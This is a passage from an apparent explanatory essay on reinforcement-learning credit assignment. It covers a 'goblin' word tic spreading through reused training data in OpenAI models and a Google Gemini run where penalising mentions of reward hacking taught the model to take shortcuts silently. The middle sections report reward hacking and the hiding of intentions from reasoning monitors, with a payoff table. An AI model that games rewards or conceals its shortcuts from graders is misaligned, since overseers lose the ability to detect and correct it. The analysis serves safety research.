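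OpenAI rewarded the habit only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but it also spread to responses without them. As mentions rose in Nerdy responses during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in the others. For example, if the share of Nerdy responses containing the word had doubled from 2% to 4%, the share of other responses containing it might have risen from 0.02% to nearly 0.04%. The same network produces both kinds of response, so a change that makes a word more likely in one setting can make it more likely everywhere.

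Reused training data then carried the habit into later models. Developers often take responses that a model wrote during reinforcement learning and use them as examples for a model to imitate, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI describes a loop:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded responses contain the tic.
3. The model produces the tic more often.
4. Developers use some of its responses as examples.
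5. Imitating them makes the tic more common still.

A model trained only to imitate examples should use a word about as often as the examples do. It can come to use the word more often if developers choose the examples from high-scoring responses and the scoring favours the word. Once the word is in the examples, imitation can maintain it without further reward, unlike the pigeon habits that Skinner attributed to repeated accidental rewards.

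GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins and gremlins less after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. GPT-5.5 never launched with that personality, but it mentioned them more than GPT-5.4 had. Its training had started before OpenAI found the cause, and its fine-tuning examples contained many goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI removed the reward responsible and filtered creature words out of its training data. It also added an instruction to suppress these words for GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding agent.

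The goblin metaphor is not a case of an agent learning a useless step towards a goal. Unlike a formatting check, which is supposed to help achieve something, the metaphor is a feature of style and had no separate outcome to contribute to, such as passing a test. A playful metaphor is also arguably what the designers had asked for.

Useless steps could still spread the way the habit did. If developers keep transcripts of successful coding episodes as training examples, and the agent ran a pointless formatting check in most of them, the next model will learn to run it too. Changing the credit rule would not remove the check from the old transcripts. It is less clear that useless steps spread as easily as odd words, because a command takes time and can fail, which creates some training pressure against it.

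### A penalty for describing a shortcut

Language models in training sometimes earn reward by taking shortcuts instead of doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

Cheng (2026), in the LessWrong thread *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

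A calculation shows why such a penalty encourages silence. Suppose a shortcut raises the expected reward by 0.5 and the penalty is 0.6. The table gives the model's gain or loss compared with doing the task honestly.

| What the model does | Penalty for mentioning the shortcut | Penalty for taking the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Takes the shortcut silently | +0.5 | −0.1 |

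When mentioning a shortcut is penalized, the model earns the most reward by taking the shortcut without mentioning it, and a larger penalty would not change that. The mention resembles the coincidental formatting check, except that it accompanies a shortcut instead of a good outcome. If the model had needed to write about each shortcut to find it, penalizing the mention would have discouraged the shortcuts too, but the silent shortcuts suggest that it often did not need to.

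Google's percentages also show that the model's vocabulary could have been a misleading measure of progress. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, in line with the features of the solutions, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there would be 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Silent shortcuts would have quadrupled, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen by only about 10%, from 89 to 80. Someone who counted only the suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

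Google compared this run with a similar one in which the penalty no longer took the model's reasoning into account. In that second run, the model mentioned hacking at a roughly constant rate throughout training, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning it in the first. The comparison is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, because it concerns what the model wrote, and shortcuts that earn reward can become more common in training without any penalty on the reasoning.

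The graders that Williams and colleagues used to find calculator hacking read the model's reasoning as well as its reply. The researchers warn that models might learn to obscure their intentions, which could make misbehaviour harder to detect. For some kinds of misbehaviour, losing access to the reasoning might make only a modest difference. When the researchers tested their forecasts on a public set of conversations, the average error for categories like calculator hacking was a factor of 2.5 if the graders could read the reasoning and 3.1 if they could not, a difference that was not statistically significant. But hiding the reasoning from graders is a milder test than training a model to keep its intentions out of its reasoning.

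Dragan and Popa use the accident to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Process reward models can create a similar pressure. If a low-scoring line reduces the reward, the model can respond by avoiding the mistake or by leaving out the line that reveals it.

### Whether better credit would have helped

These cases confirm that training can reward or punish the wrong thing in large commercial systems, as well as in laboratory models that learned to write empty steps. They are a poor guide to how often this happens, because companies choose which failures to publish and some failures are much easier to notice than others. "Goblin" stands out because people rarely use the word, and calculator hacking because it is deceptive. An audit for misbehaviour would probably not flag a needless formatting check. Audits can also miss rare failures. Williams and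 colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million.

A more accurate credit rule would not have prevented all three habits, because a credit rule only divides up the reward that the designers have chosen. If a bug adds reward for opening the browser, opening the browser causes reward. It passes the but-for test and has a positive advantage, so more accurate credit would have taught GPT-5.1 the habit faster. Likewise, under Google's penalty, mentioning the shortcut did cause the loss of reward. The designers had to correct what they were rewarding or punishing.

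The goblin case may be an exception. If the scoring model gave higher scores for playfulness but not for the word "goblin" itself, a rule that credited each word separately would have given "goblin" about zero credit. OpenAI could test this by repeating the Nerdy training with the same scoring model and a different credit rule, then counting how often the word appears.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published in December with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more general tool for such questions. The method, called Trait Selection Decomposition, measures how much different training pressures contribute to making a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Taken during training, such a measurement might reveal that a reward favors goblins before the model's responses become training examples for the next one.
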